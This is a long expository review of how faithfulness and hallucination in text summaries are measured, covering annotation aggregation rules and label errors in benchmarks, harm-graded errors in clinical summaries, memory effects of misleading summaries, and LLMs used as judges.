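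- **QAGS and FRANK:** a majority of the three annotators decides each sentence, and a summary is consistent only if all its sentences are.
- **The XSum study by Maynez and colleagues:** a majority decides whether the summary contains a hallucination, instead of the original unanimous vote.

These rules can produce very different data from the same annotator behaviour. For example, three annotators might work independently, each with a 10% chance of marking an error in a correct text and a 70% chance of spotting the error in a faulty one.

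| Annotators needed to reject a text | Correct texts rejected | Faulty texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27% | 97% |
| Two of three | 3% | 78% |
| All three | 0.1% | 34% |

SummEval's conversion uses the rule in the first row, and QAGS's applies the rule in the second row to each sentence. A detector that flags every small error will score better on labels made by the first rule, and one that flags only blatant errors will score better on labels made by the third.

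Even a majority vote can give different results depending on whether it is taken on each sentence or on the whole summary. Suppose a summary has three sentences, and each of three annotators objects to a different one. *TRUE* would label the summary consistent, because two of the three annotators accepted each sentence. According to Zhang and colleagues, *SummaC* labels a FRANK summary consistent only if most annotators found no errors in it. Here every annotator found one, so *SummaC* would label the summary inconsistent.

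The conversion rule isn't always the main reason two collections differ. After conversion, 81.6% of SummEval's summaries are consistent but only 48.1% of QAGS's CNN/DailyMail summaries are, even though SummEval has the harsher rule. QAGS took all of these CNN/DailyMail summaries from Bottom-Up, one of the less accurate systems.

In *TRUE*, the researchers checked some of the resulting labels themselves. Of 100 examples drawn at random from the eleven datasets, which also cover dialogue and other tasks, 10 had the wrong label. The label was wrong in 27 of 100 examples where one or two of the three best automatic methods disagreed with it, and in 35 of 80 where all three did. So when good detectors disagree with a human label, the label is wrong fairly often. Checking these disagreements won't find mistakes that the detectors and the annotators share.

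### One bad sentence in three

Under most definitions of faithfulness, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang and colleagues ask whether people who give one label to a whole summary apply that rule.

If the second sentence of a three-sentence summary is wrong, the labels are 1, 0, 1, where 1 means faithful and 0 means unfaithful. Under the strict rule, the summary gets the lowest label, 0, and counts as unfaithful. The mean is 0.67, and an annotator judging by general impression would probably call the summary faithful.

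The benchmarks had no human labels for single sentences, so Zhang and colleagues had five open language models judge each sentence. They then tested whether the minimum or the mean of these judgements correlated better with the benchmark's label for the whole summary. If annotators were strict and a model made no mistakes, the minimum would correlate perfectly. The mean would do worse. For summaries of M sentences, each faithful with probability p, Zhang and colleagues derive its correlation ρ:

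ρ² = M × p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1))

With three sentences and p = 0.8, ρ is 0.89. So if the model's judgements are accurate enough, a mean that does as well as the minimum suggests that the annotators were not strict. One false alarm in a correct three-sentence summary drops the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean only to 0.67, so with an unreliable model the mean can do better than the minimum even if the annotators followed the rule exactly.

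The correlations below are for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the five models. The last column comes from a manual review of summaries labeled "faithful" that contained at least one sentence all five models had rejected.

| Benchmark | Minimum | Mean | Models for which the mean did better | Rejected sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news) | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
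| AggreFact-Other (mostly answers to questions) | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm (mostly reports, papers and meetings) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval (news) | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The manual review found real errors in some text labeled "faithful". One summary said Barcelona were six points clear, but the article said the team was six games from the title. Several other confirmed errors are less serious, such as leftover links to other articles.

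The evidence that annotators *average* is weaker, and it is weakest on the two benchmarks where the mean won for every model. HaluEval's labels don't come from annotators. Its makers treated the CNN/DailyMail reference summaries as faithful and had ChatGPT write the unfaithful ones, so the 24 confirmed errors are evidence of flaws in the references rather than of how people judge a summary. On AggreFact-Other, a person checked 25 texts sentence by sentence, and only 4% mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences. A strict annotator and an averaging one would give the same label to the other 96%. More than half of the sentences in that sample were fragments or otherwise too unclear to judge, which may well have caused false alarms.

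Over half of the summaries in AggreFact-CNN come from CLIFF and FRANK, whose annotators marked words or judged single sentences. So if they did not flag an error, they more likely overlooked it than noticed it and chose to accept it.

The models' accuracy is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the test works on AggreFact-CNN only if a model is wrong about no more than 17.5% of sentences. The estimated error rates there are 12% to 16%. Zhang and colleagues write that the confidence intervals also lie below the limit, but in their table all five extend above it, to between 22% and 26%. On the other hand, their simulations show that the two correlations can be close even when annotators do a lot of averaging, so the near-ties on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm don't rule out averaging.

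A follow-up experiment avoids some of these problems by using labels that people gave to single sentences. Zhang and colleagues split 10,270 sentences from *TofuEval* and another benchmark into about five small claims each. Averaging the models' judgements of these claims worked better than taking the minimum in all ten comparisons. Annotators had accepted one sentence that said a resolution passed with unanimous support, though the source said only that "the ayes have it". But a reviewer confirmed just 9 of 20 such cases, and nobody measured how often the models misjudge claims this small.

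The reviews were small, and the researchers did them themselves. Testing whether people average across sentences when they judge a whole summary would require the same annotators to judge whole summaries and, separately, each sentence. Until then, it is safer to collect a label for every sentence and let software apply the strict rule.

### When two models contradict the label

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used a different method to look for faulty labels. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries in QAGS and the 1,600 in SummEval, and flagged a summary for review whenever the two models and the *TRUE* label did not all agree. Two of the researchers then judged all 41 flagged summaries in QAGS and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

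Where both models agreed with each other and contradicted the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 QAGS cases (71%) and 55 of 63 SummEval cases (87%). The results depend heavily on what the models had said:

| | QAGS | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Both models reported a hallucination and the label was "consistent" | Adjudicators sided with the models in 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Both models found none and the label was "inconsistent" | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |

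This pattern could mean that the original annotators overlooked errors, which are easy to confirm once somebody points them out. The models' arguments may also have swayed the adjudicators, who saw the original label, the words each model had marked and each model's reasons. A fluent argument can make a harmless paraphrase look like a mistake. The adjudicators had no guidelines beyond the models' short prompt and used their own definitions of hallucination. A fairer test would hide the models' answers and include summaries on which everyone had agreed.

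The tie-break also favoured the models' labels. If the adjudicators couldn't reach a consensus, a majority of five votes decided the final label: the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators. When the models agreed, one adjudicator's vote was enough to make their label final. Atasoy and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The adjudicators initially agreed on 88% of the QAGS cases and 83% of the SummEval cases, so the tie-break can have affected only a minority of them.

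With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS rose from 87.7% to 96.2%. The corresponding SummEval figure, 90.7%, is partly an estimate. Only 100 of the disputed summaries were re-judged, and Atasoy and colleagues assumed that the other 142 would turn out the same way, although the 100 were not a random sample. They also describe the QAGS annotators as experts, but the annotators were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The QAGS result therefore suggests only that models can catch what crowd workers miss.

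### Missed errors and different readings

Better procedure can catch errors that an annotator overlooked, but it can't settle cases where two careful annotators understand the same sentence differently. For example, the Forth Bridge article says that the first train crossed at 11 a.m. If a summary says that the bridge *reopened* at 11 a.m., one annotator may accept this as the obvious meaning, while another may object that the bridge could have reopened some minutes before a train arrived.

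Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, tried to find out how common such cases are. Professional linguists examined 770 summary sentences about council meetings from *TofuEval*, and two experts made the final decisions. They classed 131 sentences, or 17%, as ambiguous, meaning that the sentence has more than one correct reading and that the readings lead to opposite verdicts on faithfulness. The main causes were about equally common:

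- **Implicit reasoning (29%):** A boy's parents rescued him from a pit, and the summary says they "jumped in". They may have, but the article doesn't say so.
- **Meaning (29%):** The article has a "converted trawler" and the summary a "fishing boat". Whether that is right depends on what the conversion changed.
- **Context (34%):** A summary about medical cannabis says there is little evidence that "it works". The article says this about some conditions, but reports good evidence for others.

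The examples come from news stories, but the percentages are for the council meetings. I would not call all the examples ambiguous, because the cannabis summary seems plainly misleading.

 Where ambiguity ends and error begins is itself a matter of judgement, and the final labels for ambiguity had a kappa of about 0.73.

When Koupaee and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences, language models' verdicts matched the human labels better. Some of the models' apparent mistakes had been defensible readings. Removing ambiguous cases can also raise agreement among people. The high kappas in *LongNovel*, for example, come from a procedure that filtered out ambiguous and overly subjective cases.

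When two sets of labels differ mostly in one direction, this suggests that the labelers are using different definitions. In their question-answering study, Valjakka and colleagues deleted the elaborations from a set of answers and had a model label them again. The share of correct answers that the model wrongly called hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The model had been checking whether the reference supported the answers, while the human labels recorded whether the answers were true, so more careful reading would not have removed the disagreement.

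Researchers can distinguish oversights from differences in interpretation by asking annotators to cite the passage behind each label, then showing them one another's passages but not their labels. An annotator who missed the line about 11 a.m. will change the label for "2 p.m." after seeing it. If two annotators still disagree about "reopened", they interpret it differently, and a majority vote would hide that disagreement. Researchers can instead report how many annotators considered the detail unsupported, such as one of two or two of three. Publishing each person's labels also lets others apply a different rule later, as *TRUE* did with the XSum study.

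## How serious an error is for the reader

Two annotators can agree on every error in a pair of summaries and still prefer the more dangerous one, if all they do is count. Take this invented note from an emergency department, about a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting:

> Woman, 67, slipped on the second stair at home. 3 cm cut on left forearm, cleaned and dressed. Appendix removed in 1979. Takes warfarin, 5 mg a day. Head scan shows no bleeding. Blood test shows clotting is too slow. Plan: reduce warfarin to 3 mg a day, repeat blood test on Thursday.

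Two systems summarise it for her family doctor:

> A. A woman of 67 slipped on the third stair at home and had a 4 cm cut on her left forearm dressed. She had her appendix removed in 1997. A head scan showed no bleeding, but her blood was clotting too slowly. She should reduce her warfarin to 3 mg a day and have another blood test on Thursday.
>
> B. A woman of 67 slipped on the stairs at home and had a cut on her left forearm dressed. A head scan showed no bleeding, but her blood was clotting too slowly. She should take 5 mg of warfarin a day and have another blood test on Thursday.

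Summary A has three wrong numbers and mentions an old operation that the doctor doesn't need to hear about. Nobody will treat the patient differently because of a stair, a centimetre or the year she lost her appendix. Summary B has only one wrong number, but that number keeps her on a dose that is already too high and could cause serious bleeding.

PolyTope's fixed severity table treats every wrong number as critical, so it would also favour summary B. The headache specialists' rubric would too, because it took off a point per flaw. To rank the two summaries correctly, someone has to judge what a reader might do because of each error. In medicine, clinicians are the obvious choice for this.

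### The test for a "major" error

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check clinical notes written from consultation transcripts. Most of the consultations were mock appointments with a family doctor. The researchers ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, mainly to compare ways of prompting GPT-4. Two doctors checked each sentence of a note against the transcript and each sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

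The doctors counted hallucinations by sentence in the note and omissions by sentence in the transcript. Either kind of error is *major* if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and *minor* otherwise. By this test, summary A has no major errors and summary B has one.

Asgari and colleagues divide hallucinations into four types:

| Type | What the note does | Sentences |
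|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Gives information that is not in the transcript | 82 |
| Negation | Denies a clinically relevant fact | 56 |
| Contextual | Mixes topics that have nothing to do with each other | 33 |
| Causality | Gives a cause that nobody stated | 20 |

They consider negations the most worrying because they mostly appeared in the plan for the patient's care and contradicted what the doctor and patient had said. An invented cause can also mislead. In an example from *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a summary attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to "worsening control". According to the patient's record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures control.

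Omissions fall into three groups: the current problem, the patient's history (including medicines, allergies and family), and the explanations and plan. More than half of the major omissions concerned the current problem.

### Two rates with different denominators

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the error | 191 | 1,712 |
| Out of | 12,999 note sentences | 49,590 transcript sentences |
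| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per 25 notes | 4.7 | 15.9 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. That is true of a single error, but the notes had more than three major omissions for every major hallucination (last row, calculated from their totals). The published rates understate how much more common omissions are, because omissions are counted per transcript sentence and hallucinations per note sentence, and a transcript has almost four times as many sentences as a note.

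Neither rate describes a single system. One failed experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, and in another experiment clinicians wrote the notes themselves.

The failed experiment had a sensible idea behind it. The model first extracted separate facts from the transcript, then wrote the note from them. These are the errors in 25 notes, with two other prompts for comparison:

| Prompt | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
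|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt with new style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Facts extracted first | 25 | 47 | 188 |

The new style rules included instructions to keep quantities, record drug allergies and include important negative findings such as the absence of fever. The researchers also changed the template and dropped a warning that "Every decision you take is life or death", so it's hard to tell which change helped. The fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be chance, but the fall in major omissions is more convincing. In a separate series of prompts for structured records, major omissions fell from 61 to none, while hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3.

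Asgari and colleagues see this as evidence that careful prompting can bring errors below human rates. The human rates they cite, one error and four omissions per note, come from an earlier study by other researchers. In their own experiment, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions, so the experiment doesn't show which were safer. Everyone on Asgari's team worked for Tortus AI, which had used the earliest prompts in its product.

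### Harm on a scale from 0 to 7

The label "major" covers harms as different as an unnecessary blood test and a death. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) used a finer scale in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo summarise the doctor's note from each of 100 random adult visits to an emergency department in San Francisco. Two trainee emergency doctors checked the summaries for omissions, hallucinations and inaccuracies. They called a false detail an inaccuracy if the note had the correct version, and used "hallucination" only for additions with no counterpart in the note.

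A senior emergency doctor then scored how much harm each of GPT-4's errors could do. A score of 0 means no harm, 1 distress or inconvenience, 2 extra treatment, 3 temporary harm, 4 permanent harm and 7 death.

| GPT-4's errors | Summaries with at least one | Number of errors | Mean harm score | Share of all harm points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10% | 10 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Hallucination | 42% | 48 | 0.42 | 29% |
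| Omission | 47% | 64 | 0.67 | 61% |

Only a third of GPT-4's summaries had no errors, but most of the errors were evidently trivial, since the mean score across all errors was 0.57, between no harm and inconvenience. The last column gives the number of errors multiplied by their mean score, and it again suggests that omissions accounted for most of the potential harm.

The mean and the shares treat seven inconveniences as equal to one death, so they are only rough guides. Three errors scored 4 or more. Two were omissions. One summary didn't mention that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for strokes, and another left out a measurement of pressure inside the eye. The third error was a hallucination that scored 6, in a summary that gave the diagnosis as vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. Without that error, the mean for hallucinations would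 be about 0.30.

When the hospital removed identifying details from the notes before the study, it sometimes removed other words too. GPT-4 filled in such gaps 15 times, and the stroke diagnosis was one of these additions. A model that reads the full note wouldn't face those gaps, so we may learn little about hospital use from the study's most dangerous error. Many other hallucinations were follow-up instructions or advice on when to return. Williams and colleagues found these often appropriate for the patient, much like true background in a news summary. If these and the filled gaps aren't counted as errors, the share of summaries without errors rises from 33% to 47%. But 11 of the hallucinations described specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged, which could leave a patient waiting for an appointment that doesn't exist.

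A single doctor assigned the harm scores after the main analysis. The scale measures the harm an error *could* do but doesn't specify how unlikely an outcome the doctor should consider, which leaves a lot of room for judgment. The wrong stair in summary A would surely get 0, but the warfarin dose could get 2 because the patient may need extra treatment, or 7 because a bleed in the brain can kill her.

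### From 1.47% to 42%

Most of the gap between the two studies' hallucination rates arises because 1.47% is a rate per sentence and 42% is a rate per summary. Notes in the study by Asgari and colleagues averaged 29 sentences, so about 35% of the notes would contain at least one hallucination if errors were independent. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster, but it is clearly closer to 42% than the per-sentence rate is.

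The omission counts differ in the other direction. Asgari and colleagues found about 3.8 per note, compared with 0.64 per summary in the emergency department. They counted transcript sentences, so a symptom the patient describes over four sentences could count as four omissions. The emergency summaries also started from a note in which a doctor had already selected what mattered.

The studies differ on which kind of error is worse. Hallucinations were more often major than omissions in Asgari and colleagues' study, but had the lowest mean harm in Williams and colleagues' study of emergency department summaries. Definitions explain part of the difference, since a summary that reverses a finding counts as a hallucination in the first study and an inaccuracy in the second. They can't explain all of it, because the second study's inaccuracies and hallucinations combined have a mean harm of 0.47,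 still below the 0.67 for omissions. The harmless follow-up advice and filled gaps probably account for some of the rest.

*Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk et al., 2026) calls for consistent error types and structured risk assessment in this field. Until researchers have those, a hospital can use published error rates to choose between two products only if the same people tested both.

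### Correct history that gets in the way

Neither study has a category for unnecessary details. A summary could list every operation a patient has ever had and neither scheme would count that as an error, although a doctor with two minutes to read it might miss the change of dose at the end.

In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), clinicians used a 1-to-5 scale to rate notes for the team taking over a patient's care. They scored several criteria separately, including curation, which concerns how well the note's content was selected.

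| Criterion | Model's notes | Physicians' notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 | 0.16 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 | 0.38 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 | 0.44 |
| Curation | 4.24 | 4.76 | 0.52 |

The model's notes were nearly as complete as the physicians' but less well curated, as one would expect if they contained too much minor material. It's less clear that the weaker curation made them dangerous. Their safety ratings were lower, but so were their correctness ratings, and averages can't separate the effect of weaker curation from the effect of errors.

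Unimportant details are most harmful when they replace important ones. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* tested three models on intensive-care records. GPT-4's summaries contained four hallucinations, all of minor clinical significance, while those by ChatGPT and Llama 2 contained none. ChatGPT and Llama 2 also gave less information, so they had fewer statements to get wrong. Reviewers complained that these two models' summaries left out crucial details, and that one omitted significant treatments "while noting minor ones". Reviewers also complained about omissions in GPT-4's summaries but thought they presented the key events better, even though GPT-4 would rank last on a count of hallucinations.

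### A summarising tool inside hospital records

In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool built into electronic patient records, across a seven-hospital system. They studied 706 summaries of 445 hospital encounters, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

They built an automatic detector that splits a summary into small units of content and flags hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it against physicians' judgements on five more, where the two agreed on 96.95% of 295 units. In the remaining 671 summaries, the detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units. That is about seven flagged units per summary, so the share of summaries with at least one flagged unit, the kind of rate used in the emergency department study, could be close to 100%.

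The 3% disagreement in the test is large relative to a rate of only 12%. The true rate could be as low as about 9% if every disagreement was a false alarm, or as high as about 15% if every one was a missed error. Five summaries are also very few for checking a detector. Yesil Science overstates the result by describing the flagged units as fabricated clinical facts, because a hallucination can also be a garbled version of something in the record. The 11.79% figure doesn't grade errors by harm, so they could be mostly wrong details about stairs or mostly wrong doses.

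The tool used an average of only 5.8% of each patient's available notes. Notes from a hospital stay often repeat one another, so it didn't necessarily miss 94% of what mattered, but a single unused note can contain an allergy that the next doctor needs to know about. The tool's output was also unstable, as regenerated summaries had the same meaning as the originals in only 37.9% of 385 pairs.

Whether an error causes harm depends partly on whether somebody corrects it first. Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking. Their caution seems justified by *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), which studied another tool in Epic's records on 100 general medicine admissions. Becker's Hospital Review describes the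 results in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, the tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes. Trainee doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts.

Omissions are probably even harder to correct, because a reviewer has to remember or look up what is missing. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a trial in which physicians used AI-generated text in 57% of 384 final discharge notes. The article's verdict is favourable, but it names missing details as the main concern.

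### When the reader has seen the source

Even a doctor who treated the patient may not notice that a summary is wrong, because reading it could change what the doctor remembers. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people a short animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later had them read a summary of it. People who read a misleading summary were significantly less likely to recall the original event accurately.

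SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants saw either a stop sign or a yield sign at a junction, then read an AI-generated summary one or two days later. The researchers had edited some of the summaries to name the wrong sign. Participants then took a test with two possible answers to each question. Among the 328 participants in the analysis, 83.6% of those with an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those with a misleading one. The effect appeared whether people thought a human or an AI had written the text, according to Khusainov's *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026).

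The source was a video and the false detail was planted, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model's own errors change what people remember of a document. If the accurate summaries reminded people of the right sign, the 39-point gap includes that help and overstates the harm done by the wrong one. Some participants may also never have noticed the sign, so the summary would have filled a gap in their memory rather than replaced a correct one. For a doctor signing a discharge summary, the practical result could be the same either way.

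Before the memory test, the researchers asked two models for 20 summaries of the videos. Each summary contained between 7 and 21 mistakes, including extra cars and pedestrians, but 19 of them made the more serious error of never mentioning that the car hit anyone. The sample is small, with two nearly identical clips and one prompt.

In another experiment, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate written account of a domestic-violence incident, then tested the effect of an AI-generated police report a day later (*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, 2026). *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that errors in such a report can distort people's memory of an incident and their view of it. Actively reviewing the report, roughly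 what hospitals ask of doctors, gave only partial protection.

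## Language models as annotators

A language model can do an annotator's work at a fraction of the cost. Such a model, called an LLM judge, receives the source, the summary and written instructions, much as a human annotator would, and returns labels. LLM judges are fairly good at detecting false details, but they often miss true details that are not in the source.

### What a judge receives and returns

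The job usually has four steps: split the summary into claims, look for support in the source, mark the words at fault and choose a category. For the Forth Bridge summary, the instructions might read:

> List every claim in the sentence. For each one, quote the passage of the article that supports or contradicts it, or write "none". Copy the exact words at fault. Label the claim as supported, contradicted, true but unsupported, or fabricated.

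With the article and the sentence "Isambard Kingdom Brunel's bridge, which opened in 1890, reopened at 2 p.m.", a correct answer would be:

| Claim | Passage in the article | Words at fault | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is Brunel's | None | "Isambard Kingdom Brunel's" | Fabricated |
| The bridge opened in 1890 | None | "which opened in 1890" | True but unsupported |
| The bridge reopened at 2 p.m. | "the first train crossed at 11 a.m." | "at 2 p.m." | Contradicted |

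*Enoki* (2026) describes a detector that produces both claims, which are easier to verify, and spans, which are easier to correct. It extracts claims that stay linked to their wording, checks each against the source and maps the unsupported ones back to spans.

Some errors are hard to identify precisely by marking a span of text. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a summary that says Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin are "both 39 years old", when the source gives Armstrong's age as 38. Marking the phrase doesn't show whose age is wrong, so the researchers have judges describe each error in a sentence instead.

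*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) tested several language-model judges on summaries of 192 conversations between people and AI assistants. The judges detected hallucinations better when the prompt included the researchers' list of error types, though their overall performance was moderate.

### True details that judges let through

To label "1890" correctly, a language model has to check whether the article supports the date without relying on what it learned in training, then use that knowledge or a search to check whether the date is true.

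Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, tested how well judges manage this. They took correct news summaries and attached short descriptions to the people and places in them. Some descriptions were true, as in "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom", and some were false, as in "Belfast, a city in America". The resulting test set, FHSumBench, has 1,336 summaries, divided about equally between true additions, false additions and no additions. These are the judges' F1 scores for telling the three groups apart, where random guessing scores 0.32:

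| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Check the source, then retrieve missing background | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Details that were true but absent from the article were the main difficulty. Qi and colleagues examined 30 mistakes that GPT-4o made after reasoning step by step. In 19 of them, it found no hallucination, either because it relied on background knowledge or because it treated the added description as coming from the article.

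Retrieving background corrected up to 11 of those 19 mistakes. Existing databases lacked many of the entities, so Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write the background, which made it less independent as evidence. When Llama 3 used the database Wikidata instead, its score fell from 0.46 to 0.31.

The planted descriptions are also rather artificial. Many human annotators would accept as common knowledge that Belfast is in the United Kingdom, and FaithBench's annotators might have called the addition benign. Some of the "mistakes" may therefore reflect a more permissive definition of support.

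### Errors in 128 of 500 "consistent" summaries

Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested judges on errors that a summariser had made itself. They started from DeFacto, a dataset from Liu, Deb and colleagues' *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022). Crowd workers had checked summaries of XSum articles by the model PEGASUS, explained any errors and corrected them. Most summaries had only one annotator. On 100 summaries with three annotators, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 for the presence of extrinsic errors and only 0.19 for intrinsic ones.

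Peisakhovsky and colleagues relabelled 1,650 of these summaries themselves. They first turned the workers' explanations into lists of separate errors. Only a quarter of the explanations were usable without changes. They then told a language model to suggest further errors, too many rather than too few, and accepted or rejected each one.

The number of known errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of the 500 summaries that crowd workers had considered consistent, 128 contained errors. The researchers also dropped 181 summaries from the whole set because they couldn't decide whether a suggestion was right. Their totals imply that 88 of these came from the 500, which leaves 284 that were clearly consistent.

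They then asked four models from 2024 to find the errors in 1,265 of the summaries. Recall is the share of known errors that a model found, and precision is the share of its reports that were correct.

| Model, with step-by-step reasoning | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
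| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

A four-step procedure that made the models split each summary into claims and check them one by one lowered the average F1 from 0.60 to 0.55. The procedure is easier to audit but not necessarily more accurate. Asking for a simple yes or no was no better, and the models missed more faulty summaries than when they had to list every error.

Many false alarms were about omissions, even though the prompt covered only what the summary contained. For example, a model making this mistake would call the Forth Bridge summary inconsistent because it didn't mention that nobody was hurt. The models also often rejected details that a reader could deduce from the article.

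For all four models, true additions were the most common kind of missed error. For example, a source says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu. To test whether the models missed these details because they were true, annotators replaced them with similar but false ones. The models detected 88.1% of the replacements. They might have caught some of the original details on a second attempt, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a change. The source supports neither the true name nor a false one, so a judge that relied only on the source would have treated them alike.

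### Hotel highlights

*Real-World Summarization* tests judges on one-sentence advertisements that a language model wrote from hotel descriptions. It uses three error categories:

- **Non-checkable:** the description doesn't contain the information.
- **Misleading:** the information is in the description, but the highlight takes it out of context.
- **Incorrect:** the highlight contradicts the description.

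The label "non-checkable" suits an annotator who has only the source, because the annotator doesn't have to decide whether the detail is true. It would cover both "1890" and "Brunel".

Two sets of crowd workers and several models marked errors in the same highlights. In the F1 scores below, any overlap between spans counts as a match, even if their categories differ.

| Marked by | Longer descriptions: spans | F1 with first / second workers | Shorter descriptions: spans | F1 with first / second workers |
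|---|---|---|---|---|
| First workers | 176 | – / 0.34 | 144 | – / 0.28 |
| Second workers | 154 | 0.34 / – | 161 | 0.28 / – |
| GPT-4o | 258 | 0.19 / 0.26 | 298 | 0.27 / 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 | 85 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 93 | 0.20 / 0.23 |

GPT-4o marked about one and a half to two times as many spans as either set of workers. Asking the models to be more lenient made them mark even more. OpenAI's o3-mini had the opposite problem, marking very few spans, although most of its marks were accurate.

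On the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with the workers about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers' conclusion that no model matched the agreement between people holds only for the longer descriptions. Low overlap with these workers also isn't strong evidence against GPT-4o, because the human standard was low. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and when the company's own experts reviewed 60 of the workers' marks, 32 marked text that had no error. GPT-4o often gave nonsensical reasons for its marks, which is stronger evidence against it.

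### Newer judges

More recent models have improved on parts of the task. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 6,461 texts with human-marked spans, more than half of them summaries. Its word-level F1 against the human marks was 0.50 on all the summaries and 0.39 on those from FaithBench. Reasoning before answering raised its average over six tasks from 0.43 to 0.50.

Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement about where an error begins and ends. GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped 74.9% of the human-marked spans, though some of its marks were so long that they may have overlapped an error by chance. The FaithBench score is also hard to interpret because Huang and Lane reduced the dataset's three labels to two, hallucinated and not hallucinated. If benign spans count as hallucinated, a judge that accepts harmless background loses points.

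Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini had missed entirely, and it attributed 64% of them to human labelling errors. If those classifications and the remaining human labels are correct, GPT-5-mini marked at least part of about 89% of the real errors. But no person checked GPT-5.4's classifications, and it may accept some true additions for the same reason that GPT-5-mini missed them.

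Judging whole claims is easier than finding the exact words at fault. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with human annotators on 80% to 95% of claims from AI search answers. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted. The researchers think the model applied their rule against overstatement more strictly than the annotator did.

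Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested stronger judges on sentences that models had written from structured data. They compared the judges' faithfulness ratings with human ratings on 108 sentences not used to develop the prompt. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.76 for Claude Opus 5, 0.71 for Kimi K3 and 0.35 for DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview.

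Some of the data was deliberately false, such as the wrong year for a battle. A sentence that repeats the wrong year is faithful to the data and deserves full marks. On a five-point scale, Kimi K3 rated sentences 0.35 points higher than people did when the data was true, but only 0.16 points higher when it was false. So a judge's knowledge still had a small effect on its ratings in 2026, at least in this task.

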